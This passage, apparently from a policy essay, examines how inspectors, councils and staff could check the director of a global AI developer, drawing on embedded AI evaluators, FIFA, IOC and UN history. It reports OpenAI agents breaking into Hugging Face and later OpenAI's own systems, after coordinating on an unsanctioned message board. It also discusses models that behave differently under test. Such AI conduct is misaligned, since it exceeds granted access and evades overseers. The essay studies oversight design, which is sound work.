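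The affair came out because staff reported problems internally in 2020 and the outside investigators could then read emails and interview people. They published their findings in September 2021, almost four years after the China edition. The board's decision to hire them was also unusually easy, since Kim and Georgieva had both left the Bank. A board might hesitate to investigate a director who was still in office and controlled the world's only frontier AI.

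### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The closest thing to an inspector of an AI developer today is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it remained unclear who would fund these outsiders, how much they would see and who they would report to.

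Anthropic's program started first. In October the company admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted text.

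Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. A developer without competitors would not have that reason, though theft would still be a danger.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

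OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. The terms of the individual agreements are narrower than that list.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing power. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

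Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nobody in the program can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. WilmerHale would have struggled to work out what happened in the *Doing Business* affair under these rules.

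OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. They may deepen, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. An assessor who finds the terms too strict can withdraw, but OpenAI can then invite someone else.

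### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their report in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Without outside investigators, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

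OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions the investigation would cover. Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, were out of scope. The investigators were to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, bringing the total to six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted in the text.

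Their main source on the agents' reasoning was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. Even perfect readers could have missed rare misbehavior in a sample of that size. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs, a random sample of 1,300 runs has a 73% chance of including at least one bad run. If it misbehaves in one of every 10,000, the chance falls to 12%, and inspectors would need about 30,000 runs to raise it to 95%. These figures don't apply if the developer chooses which runs to hand over, because it can leave out the bad ones.

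METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehavior to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Such an investigation probably could not be done in six days.

The investigators also acknowledged their dependence on OpenAI. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly acknowledges that METR let companies leave the exercise without public notice and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. METR (2026) also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

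But dependence has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, because a staff survey the company relied on was small and badly framed. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

### Who can cut off access?

Britain's AI Security Institute meets the first two conditions better than METR does. The British government, rather than any AI company, appoints its leaders and funds it. The institute still depends on voluntary agreements to see models before release.

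In early September the institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to test. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to it. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes the report of this request to Politico's unnamed sources.

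The US government reversed its position in October, according to a newspaper report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

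The institute had no way to enforce its access against a company or the government behind it. Inspectors of a global developer could have the same problem if most of its data centers were in one country. That country could deny them visas or declare a building secret on national security grounds, even if the developer wanted to let them in.

The next table applies the five conditions to the main cases.

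| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic expects nonprofits to use their own funds | Much of what internal risk teams see | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models and records | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | No |
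| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR; OpenAI gave computing credits | Records within a set scope | Yes, with redactions | No |
| AI Security Institute | British government | British government | What companies agree to share | Depends on its agreements | No |

### What a monopoly would change

Competition helped inspectors gain this access. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's, and an evaluator whom one company turns away can still work with another. METR can criticize Anthropic knowing that it has other companies to study. A single developer would face no such pressure, and inspectors who lost access to it would have no frontier systems left to inspect.

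Without rivals' models, inspectors would have to compare the developer's systems with its earlier ones. The charter should therefore require the developer to preserve those earlier systems and let inspectors run them. The comparison would help reveal changes, but not a fault that had been there from the start.

The World Bank's lifetime ban on rehiring Panel members would be hard to copy, because an inspector who could never work for the only developer might have nowhere else to use their skills. High pay and long terms would help. Another common protection is rotation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission transfers the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants after some years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. An AI inspectorate could move people between data centers, but they would still be dealing with the same organization and management.

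A treaty could nevertheless give inspectors a much stronger position than they have now. METR and Transluce have whatever access a company agrees to, while a charter could make access a legal right that the developer's court enforces. The founders could meet the five conditions in roughly this way:

- A panel that includes countries outside the project appoints the chief inspector for one long term. The developer can object to an individual inspector only on security grounds, and the court decides.
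- The inspectorate gets a fixed share of the project's spending. If the project cost $1 trillion, 0.1% would be $1 billion. It also gets its own computing power.
- Inspectors choose which records, models and staff to examine, and the developer must keep records of its decisions. Destroying them is grounds for dismissal.
- They publish on a fixed schedule. The court rules on disputed redactions.
- They can pause a training run or release for a few days, until the court or the council decides whether to extend the pause.

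Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments, so that no assessor depends on one client. A common fund would not work with a single company, but a fixed share written into the charter could serve the same purpose. The European Commission has also begun to consider how independent outside evaluators must be. Its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, which might eventually produce standards that a charter could borrow.

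The power to pause work is the most contentious of the five. Inspectors who have it will sometimes halt safe work, and they may be lenient with the developer to avoid blame for delays. They also share some responsibility for whatever they allow to continue. But without this power, they could discover a dangerous training run and be unable to stop it from finishing before the council met.

The founders could also pay for two inspectorates, appointed by different panels, and have each examine the most dangerous runs separately. If each missed half of all serious problems and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only a quarter. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would examine the same developer and both could miss problems in a model that behaved differently under test. A director would still find it harder to win over two teams than one, and each team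 would have a reason to look for what the other had missed.

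## How do leaders of international bodies keep themselves in power?

Councils, courts and inspectorates cannot restrain a leader who controls the people in them. Several heads of international bodies have stayed in office for decades by winning over, choosing or replacing those people. The best-documented cases come from sport, where one federation usually governs each game worldwide and a country that leaves has nowhere else to compete. Sports federations are mostly private associations with far less at stake than a global AI developer would have, but their presidents also run a monopoly and have to keep a worldwide membership satisfied.

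### The smallest group whose support is enough

Selectorate theory tries to explain how leaders keep power. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. They argue that leaders care more about effective public policy when the winning coalition is large. The theory applies to companies and other organizations as well as governments, according to Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*.

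Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend on staying in office. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $10 million, which may be enough to make them overlook bad policies. If she needs a million supporters, she can give each only $100, and would do better to spend the money on something they can all use, such as a hospital.

Supporters who defect also take a risk, because a challenger may promise them a share and then rely on other people after winning. Where leaders draw a small coalition from a large selectorate, each supporter is easy to replace, so this risk is greatest and supporters tend to stay loyal.

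At FIFA, which governs world football, 211 national associations have one vote each. *Who is standing in the FIFA presidential election* (2026) points out that Spain, the world champions, have the same voting power as San Marino, the lowest-ranked team. If there are two candidates and every association votes, 106 votes are enough to win. A president with billions of dollars to distribute can offer each supporter a great deal. But the winning coalition is just over half the selectorate, so a supporter who defects has a fair chance of a place in the next coalition. The theory therefore predicts generous rewards at FIFA but only moderate loyalty.

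A president may not need to win over 106 associations separately, because many of them follow their regional confederation. The African, Asian and South American confederations have about 110 votes between them, so their three leaders could in principle decide the presidency. But associations don't always vote the way their confederation wants. In 2016 the Asian and African confederations, with about 100 votes, both backed Sheikh Salman of Bahrain, yet he lost to Gianni Infantino by 88 votes to 115. The ballot is secret, which makes it hard to punish associations that defy their confederation.

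### What FIFA pays its voters

João Havelange won the FIFA presidency in 1974 largely by courting African and Asian associations that his predecessor had neglected. He promised them more places at the World Cup and help with training, which he paid for with sponsors' money. He stayed in office for 24 years. His successor, Sepp Blatter, gave every association a regular grant and launched a program that built pitches and headquarters.

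Many of these associations had been getting very little, so it was hard to tell patronage from fair treatment. But in 2013 FIFA's own ethics judge found that Havelange had also taken bribes from ISL, a marketing company that had bought World Cup rights. *Quid Pro Quo! Organization Theoretical Remarks about FIFA's Legitimacy* (Richau, Emrich and Follert, 2019) analyzes FIFA under Blatter and Infantino as a political machine, an organization whose leaders exchange benefits for political support.

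In March 2026, FIFA budgeted $2.7 billion for its development program, Forward, in 2027–2030, an eightfold increase on the period before 2016 (FIFA, 2026). Its release did not say how much each association would get. According to Associated Press' *FIFA will propose $6.3 billion funding for soccer development, AP sources say*, each association was originally to get $10 million over four years, which FIFA then proposed to raise to $25 million. The table also includes figures from Goal's *CAF president Patrice Motsepe backs Gianni Infantino for re-election as FIFA President*, ABC Color's *Infantino detalla a federaciones que con la nueva filial recibirán 24 millones$* (2026) and Dunbar's *Infantino's opponents at FIFA call for $10M payments to federations* (2026).

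| Period or proposal | Payment per association |
|---|---|
| Before 2016, by Infantino's account | $1 million over four years |
| Current cycle | $8 million over four years |
| 2027–2030, as first planned | $10 million over four years |
| 2027–2030, if members accepted private investors (July 2026) | $20 million over four years |
| Infantino's opponents (September 2026) | A single extra payment of $10 million |
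| 2027–2030, FIFA's latest proposal (October 2026) | $25 million over four years |

Infantino's figure for the years before 2016 seems to cover only the regular grant, since Blatter also paid for buildings. The increase is still very large.

A payment of $25 million over four years, or $6.25 million a year, would be about 1% of the income of England's Football Association, which takes in roughly £500 million a year. In San Marino, which has about 34,000 people, it would come to more than $180 a year per person. FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, claimed in December 2025 that 150 countries would have no football without FIFA. He may have exaggerated, but an association that depends on FIFA for most of its budget has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with him.

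FIFA offers the $25 million to all 211 associations, including those that oppose Infantino. That is more than the 106 whose votes he needs, which are the only ones the theory would suggest paying, because he cannot see who votes for him and openly favouring some associations would cause trouble. Equal payments are easier for a rival to match. An incumbent's main advantage is that he can arrange the money before the vote, while a challenger can only promise it.

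### The revolt of 2026

On 28 July 2026 Infantino announced a plan to put the commercial rights to FIFA's main tournaments into a new company. Investors led by Joshua Kushner, whose brother is President Trump's son-in-law, would pay $4.2 billion for a 20% stake. Infantino told the member associations that they could each expect $20 million in the next four-year cycle if they agreed, and $10 million if they refused.

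The European, Asian and North American confederations asked FIFA's president to resign. UEFA, the European confederation, also called for a boycott of FIFA's competitions, and he dropped the plan within days. The three confederations had about 136 votes, easily enough to replace him, but the next presidential election was not until March 2027 and they had not agreed on a candidate.

In September, as Dunbar reports, the European and North American leaders proposed the extra $10 million per association, apparently to reassure members that they would not lose money without Infantino. Infantino then sent the confederations his $25 million plan. One of the Associated Press's sources said the confederations themselves had suggested using FIFA's reserves. In October, Infantino apologized for how he had handled the investor plan, and FIFA set up a working group on its governance, according to Goal's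 *Gianni Infantino issues public apology*.

Sheikh Salman, who still led the Asian confederation, endorsed Infantino despite having accused him of a "fundamental breach of trust". At a meeting of the African confederation in November, its president asked delegates to give Infantino a standing ovation for the funding increase. Daily Sabah's *Motsepe throws CAF's full weight behind Infantino's re-election bid* reports that Philippe Diallo, the French candidate running against Infantino, joined in the applause.

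FIFA plans to start the new payments in January 2027. The associations are due to approve the plan in March, at the same Congress that elects the president. The third candidate is Kozo Tashima of Japan. If all three stand, a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes to win in the first round. In a final round between two candidates, Infantino would need 42 more votes for a majority if all 64 African and South American associations kept their promises to support him and every association voted.

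The offer of $20 million did not persuade members to accept the investors, but $25 million seems to have helped Infantino recover after he gave in. Patronage may therefore work better for keeping a leader in office than for forcing through an unpopular policy. An AI developer's charter could weaken patronage by fixing each country's share of the profits in advance and banning new payments in the year before an election.

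### Choosing one's own electors

Existing members of the International Olympic Committee elect new ones. The founders wanted members who would not take orders from their governments, and self-selection offers some protection against government control. But a president who influences nominations can gradually fill the electorate with allies.

Juan Antonio Samaranch of Spain led the International Olympic Committee from 1980 to 2001. In 1995 the members raised their retirement age from 75 to 80, which let him stay for another term. By the time he left, most members had joined during his presidency. They had no formal duty to vote for him, but few would have wanted to oppose him after being invited into such an exclusive body.

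Petropoulos and colleagues would require a supermajority to approve each country's representative, which creates a milder version of this problem. Governments could instead let a court decide whether a nominee is qualified.

### Reinterpreting term limits

After the scandals under Blatter, FIFA limited its presidents to three four-year terms. Infantino took office in February 2016 to finish Blatter's term. In 2022 the FIFA Council, which Infantino chairs, decided that his service from 2016 to 2019 did not count toward the limit, as Championat's *Инфантино будет переизбираться на пост президента ФИФА* reports. If he wins re-election in March 2027, he can stay until 2031, for a total of 15 years under a rule that seemed to allow 12.

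The Council's interpretation has some basis, because Infantino did serve less than a full term. The US Constitution counts a partial term toward the president's limit if the successor serves more than two years of it. Infantino served over three, so his partial term would have counted under that rule. A charter for an AI developer should state how to count partial terms and leave any dispute to a court.

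A single non-renewable term would avoid much of this. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve one eight-year term, so they cannot use their powers to win another. But a leader who never faces re-election has less reason to listen to the body's members. A director on a single term would therefore still need to be subject to dismissal for misconduct, and might also need to be barred from taking another senior post at the developer afterwards.

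### Replacing the watchdogs

In May 2016 FIFA's Congress gave the Council temporary power to appoint and dismiss members of the committees that were supposed to supervise FIFA's leaders. Domenico Scala, who chaired the audit committee and had helped design FIFA's reforms, resigned in protest.

A year later the Council declined to nominate three watchdogs for another term. Cornel Borbély investigated ethics cases and Hans-Joachim Eckert judged them. They had banned Blatter from football, and they said hundreds of cases were still open. Miguel Maduro, a former senior lawyer at the EU's Court of Justice, chaired the governance committee. His committee had stopped Vitaly Mutko, then Russia's deputy prime minister, from standing for re-election to the Council because football officials were supposed to be politically neutral. Maduro later told British lawmakers that Infantino had pressed him to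 let Mutko stand.

FIFA said it wanted more geographic and gender diversity. Its choice for the ethics court, Vassilios Skouris, was a former president of the EU's Court of Justice, so it was hard to call him unqualified. But qualifications do not make up for insecure tenure, because even a distinguished watchdog will notice if their predecessor lost the job soon after making an unwelcome decision.

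Leaders who control oversight bodies can also influence who runs against them. FIFA's electoral committee checks candidates' eligibility and integrity before deciding who can stand for president in 2027 (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*). A rejected candidate can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an outside tribunal in Switzerland. An AI developer would need a similar appeals process, with decisions made before the vote.

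### Controlling the money and the records

Tamás Aján of Hungary helped run the International Weightlifting Federation for 44 years, first as general secretary and from 2000 as president. In January 2020 the German broadcaster ARD aired allegations of corruption and hidden doping cases. The federation then hired the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren to investigate.

McLaren reported that Aján had kept control partly by collecting doping fines in cash, withdrawing large amounts of cash from the federation's accounts and keeping colleagues from seeing the full finances. The investigators could not account for $10.4 million. They also found 40 hidden positive doping tests and evidence of vote buying at the federation's elections. Aján denied wrongdoing but resigned in April 2020, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for life in 2022.

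Rivals could read Infantino's offers in his letters and outbid them, but Aján's board could not judge his spending because he controlled the evidence. At an AI developer, unaccounted-for computing power would be the equivalent of missing cash. A director could give a friendly government extra access to a model without sending it any money. Auditors would therefore need to reconcile the developer's computing logs as carefully as its bank statements.

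### The same problem among governments

Governments, like sports officials, can keep the leaders they elect in office for a long time. Edouard Saouma of Lebanon led the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization from 1976 to 1993, and Jacques Diouf of Senegal led it from 1994 to 2011. Governments elected each of them three times.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives every member state one vote. In 1976 its director-general, Edouard Saouma, introduced a program that let him quickly approve small projects that governments requested. The program was useful in emergencies, but critics accused him of using it to reward supporters. The United States and other large donors opposed his re-election in 1987 and lost, because they paid most of the FAO's budget but did not have a majority of the votes. The United States later succeeded in having José Bustani removed as head of the Organisation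 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

In 2009, two years after a critical outside evaluation, the member states of the Food and Agriculture Organization limited future directors-general to two four-year terms. Jacques Diouf, the director-general at the time, kept his existing term. Governments may find it easier to adopt a term limit when it does not apply to the leader they have to work with, which is a good reason to write one into an AI developer's charter before anyone has the job.

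### What ended or limited long rule

In late 1998 it emerged that organizers in Salt Lake City had given members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and their relatives cash, scholarships and other gifts while seeking the 2002 Winter Olympics. Ten members resigned or lost their seats. In March 1999 the remaining members voted 86 to 2 to express confidence in the IOC's president, Juan Antonio Samaranch.

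Pressure to change the rules came mainly from outside the IOC. The US Congress held hearings, and sponsors worried about their association with the Games. That December the IOC limited future presidents to one eight-year term and one four-year term. It also made members seek re-election every eight years, lowered the retirement age for new members to 70, and reserved 15 seats for athletes. US prosecutors charged two leaders of the Salt Lake City bid, but a judge acquitted them in 2003.

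The IOC's term limit has held so far. Thomas Bach became president in 2013, and ten years later some members urged him to change the rules and stay. He declined, and left in June 2025. But a term limit can remove a leader without removing the leader's coalition. Kirsty Coventry won the election to succeed Bach with 49 of 97 votes. Many observers thought she was his preferred candidate, and most of the voters had joined the IOC during his presidency.

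FIFA's members were no more willing than the IOC's to act against their president, Sepp Blatter. On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of the United States, which accused them and others of taking bribes for television and marketing rights. Swiss prosecutors also announced an investigation into the choice of hosts for the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. Two days later, Blatter won a fifth term "as if nothing had happened" (Naím 2015). He led 133 to 73 in the first round, and his opponent withdrew.

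Four days later, Blatter announced that he would step down. In October, Coca-Cola, McDonald's, Visa and the brewer of Budweiser called on him to leave at once. He refused, but FIFA's ethics committee suspended him within a week. Swiss courts later acquitted him of criminal charges over a payment to a colleague, so the prosecutors' influence on FIFA did not depend on convicting its president.

Prosecutors can also become too close to the people they investigate. Switzerland's attorney general, Michael Lauber, held undocumented meetings with FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, while Lauber's office was handling football cases. Lauber offered to resign in 2020 after a court found that he had lied about one of the meetings. A special prosecutor investigated Infantino over the meetings and dropped the case in 2023.

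The investor plan may lead to another case. UEFA has said it is preparing a complaint for criminal mismanagement under Swiss law and has asked American courts for evidence, but it had not filed the complaint when The Free Press Journal's *UEFA Prepares Criminal Case Against FIFA President Gianni Infantino* appeared. The Whistler's *UEFA Pursues Criminal Case Against Infantino Over FIFA Asset Sale* reports that UEFA alleges Infantino developed the plan in secret for over a year and gave some officials only hours to consider it. No court has tested these claims, and FIFA has defended the plan as a way to raise money for football development.

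### Did the members choose freely?

Infantino's supporters can argue that he has done what his voters wanted. Patrice Motsepe, who leads the African confederation, attributed its endorsement to "the history and the support that Gianni has given to African football" (Brown, 2026, *African associations back Infantino as he promises more funding*). The World Cup earns most of its money from a few rich markets, and equal grants share that money with countries that could never host the tournament. Voters in national elections also reward politicians who send money to their region, and few people call this corruption.

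This is a serious defense of the grants, but it does not excuse the other methods. A leader who uses common funds to reward voters is more acceptable if opponents have a fair chance, independent officials enforce the rules, and he has to leave office on time. The defense also equates associations with the people they represent. The associations' officials vote for FIFA's president, while players and supporters usually have no say. An official who wants a new headquarters may support a president whom most players would reject. If countries voted on who led a global AI developer, a dictator could likewise trade his country's vote for technology that mainly benefited him.

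Formal rules give only limited evidence about how leaders behave. In 2015 Play the Game, a Danish initiative that studies the governance of sport, used its Sports Governance Observer to score 35 Olympic federations on transparency, democratic procedures, internal checks and support for their members. The average was about 45%. FIFA came second with about 68%, in the year of the Zurich arrests. It had adopted many good rules, but the score could not measure how well its leaders followed them. An AI developer could also score well on such an index while its director quietly chose the people who enforced the rules.

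### Which outside checks would an AI developer still face?

The voting rule would largely determine whom the director had to please. With one vote per country, the director could win over many small states, as FIFA's presidents have done. In MacAskill's plan, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, so the director's winning coalition might be a single government. If reappointing the director required both a majority of countries and a majority of investment, the coalition would be larger and patronage more expensive.

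Prosecutors could charge FIFA's officials because FIFA is a private association without the immunity of a UN body. A developer founded by treaty would probably be more like the Food and Agriculture Organization, which is a UN body, and its director might be immune from prosecution for official acts. The founders could exclude bribery, fraud and the destruction of records from that immunity. They would also need a neutral prosecutor, since a host government could otherwise control the director by threatening charges.

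Bank transfers would help investigators pursue only some kinds of corruption. American prosecutors could pursue foreign football officials partly because bribes had passed through US banks. The developer would also pay its suppliers through banks, so investigators might be able to pursue bribes there too, unless the treaty shielded its accounts. But a director who traded early access to a model for a government's vote would leave no suspicious transfer. A public register of who had access, and on what terms, could make such deals easier to spot.

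Sponsors would offer almost no protection, because the developer would not need their brands on its products and would lose little if they disapproved.

UEFA's boycott threat is more relevant, because FIFA needs European teams to stage a World Cup that people will pay to watch. Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment could have similar leverage over an AI developer. They would have to act together before the developer had all the chips it needed. They would also have to be willing to go without its AI for a while, whereas European football could have survived quite well without FIFA.

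## Can the staff act as a check?

A director who has won over the council and replaced the watchdogs still needs employees to carry out orders. At an AI developer, engineers could refuse to hide a failed safety test, or tell an outsider that the director had hidden one. Whether they would depends on whom they think they work for and what is likely to happen to them afterwards.

### The international civil servant

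International organizations once borrowed most of their officials from governments. The British official Maurice Hankey planned to run the League of Nations this way, with nine national secretaries who would each bring a staff from their own country. Eric Drummond, the League's first secretary-general, instead built a single staff that answered only to the League. In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961), then UN secretary-general, traces part of this idea to the British civil service, whose members serve whichever party is in power.

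The UN Charter was written to keep the organization's staff independent of governments. Article 100 forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Article 101 puts efficiency, competence and integrity ahead of a wide spread of nationalities in hiring. New staff also make a solemn declaration to act with only the UN's interests in view. In 1945 some governments wanted a right to approve the hiring of their own citizens, but most member states refused because this would have let governments pressure the secretary-general.

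An AI developer's charter could copy these rules. A Canadian engineer would then have a duty to record a dangerous test result even if Canada wanted to release the model.

### Can anyone be neutral?

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought this ideal was a fiction. He told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". In 1960 he had proposed replacing the secretary-general with three people, one each from the Western, Soviet and non-aligned countries.

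His complaint had some basis. In September 1960 Andrew Cordier, an American temporarily in charge of the UN operation in the Congo, closed the capital's radio station and the country's main airports. This mostly hurt Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister whom the Soviet Union supported. The Security Council had instructed the UN to assist the Congolese government, which was no help because two rival groups each claimed to be that government.

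Hammarskjöld conceded that everyone has sympathies and ideals, but argued that officials can still act neutrally if they watch themselves closely, as judges have to. When their instructions are vague, they can look to the UN Charter, legal precedents and committees of member states, and report fully on what they do. He thought that if an official follows these rules and still angers a government, the conflict is a sign of the official's neutrality.

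This is a good answer to the claim that neutrality is impossible, but it is less helpful to an outsider judging whether a particular official was neutral. Hammarskjöld called this ultimately "a question of integrity", which outsiders can't observe directly. Staff who interpret a vague model specification should therefore have to record why they chose one reading over another, so that inspectors can check whether their choices keep favoring the same country.

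### The loyalty crisis

The most serious early attack on the UN staff's independence came from the United States. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury investigated whether American UN employees were communists. Some employees refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. In December the grand jury claimed that a large group of disloyal Americans had infiltrated the UN, but it indicted nobody.

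The secretary-general, Trygve Lie, asked three outside lawyers what to do. They advised him that refusing to answer such questions was grounds for dismissal, and he dismissed the employees who had refused, including some with permanent contracts. He also let the FBI work inside the UN's headquarters to screen American staff.

Twenty-one of the dismissed employees went to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the General Assembly had created in 1949 to hear disputes between the UN and its staff. In 1953 the tribunal ruled for eleven of them. It wanted four of them reinstated, but Hammarskjöld, who had just succeeded Lie, declined, so it awarded those four money instead. The awards to all eleven came to $179,420, an average of about $16,300.

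The United States did not want the UN to pay. On 9 December 1953 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. The judges said by nine votes to three that it could not. The International Court of Justice's *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) reasons as follows:

1. The tribunal's statute made its judgments final and protected its members from dismissal, so it was a real court and not an advisory committee.
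2. A final judgment binds the parties. The parties were the employee and the UN as a whole, which the secretary-general merely represented.
3. The General Assembly is part of the UN, so the judgment bound it too.
4. The Assembly's power over the budget did not change this, because it has to pay debts that the UN already owes.

Some governments objected that the Assembly could not create a body with power over itself. The judges replied that national parliaments do this whenever they set up courts. The League's Assembly had refused to honor some of its own tribunal's awards in 1946, but the judges declined to follow that example because the League was then closing down under different rules.

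The General Assembly accepted the opinion, and the employees got their money. This was an important victory because the UN's most powerful member had lost to eleven people it considered disloyal. But the International Court of Justice also said that the Assembly could abolish the tribunal or change its rules for future cases. The Assembly had already changed the rules on the day it asked for the opinion. Under the new rules, the secretary-general could pay an employee, normally no more than two years' salary, instead of obeying an order to take them back.

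Hammarskjöld later said in a lecture that dismissing someone on a government's mere suspicion would amount to taking instructions from that government, and that the United States had come to accept this. He did not mention Lie's dismissals. The tribunal had compensated people dismissed in the purge but had not prevented the dismissals.

### Staff on loan

A government has more influence over officials who expect to return to its service. Hammarskjöld thought that some officials on loan were useful, but that the UN would struggle to stay independent if they made up more than about a third of its staff.

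The Soviet Union sent nearly all its UN staff on loan and made them hand over part of their salaries. One of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from Soviet service. The UN barred him from its building and let his contract expire, although his managers had praised his work. He lost at the Administrative Tribunal, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no legal error that justified overturning the tribunal's decision.

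China also lent officials to the UN on short contracts and took a share of their pay. Close ties to a government can influence even senior officials. In 2017 Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who led the UN's economic and social department, had security guards remove a Uyghur activist from a UN meeting. He later said on Chinese television that he had to defend his country's interests, which the UN's declaration of office forbids.

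A new AI developer would probably have to borrow many experts from governments and companies. It could limit conflicts of interest by keeping them out of decisions in which their home employer has a stake. But in MacAskill's plan most of the technical staff would work for a private contractor, so an oath for international officials would not apply to them unless the contract required it.

### How often does the UN protect whistleblowers?

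Rules like Article 100 protect staff from governments but leave them under the authority of the organization's head, so these rules do little to help an employee who wants to report that person.

The UN's Joint Inspection Unit studied this problem across 28 UN bodies in *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018). It compared 23 written policies with 22 indicators of good practice, interviewed over 400 people, and surveyed staff. None of the policies met every standard.

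Of the 15,862 people who answered the survey, 45% said they had seen or known of misconduct in the past five years, and fewer than half of these had reported it. Among those who had reported misconduct or helped with an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation. Only 40% of these people reported the retaliation, and only about one in ten took it to an ethics office, the office meant to help them. Only about a tenth of UN personnel answered the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, but the results suggest that official figures miss most cases.

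From 2012 to 2016, 18 organizations received 278 formal complaints of retaliation. They found enough initial evidence to investigate 62 and confirmed retaliation in 20, or 7% of all complaints. Some of the other complaints were probably weak, but many organizations had no outside body to hear an appeal if the ethics office rejected a complaint. When employees of such organizations took retaliation cases to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, they won 66% of them.

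Rank also mattered. Cronin and Afifi interviewed 17 people who had reported misconduct or retaliation. All but one of those who had reported someone senior to them suffered retaliation, and more than half lost their contracts or left. The exact proportions mean little because this was a small group of volunteers, but the danger of reporting one's own boss is unsurprising.

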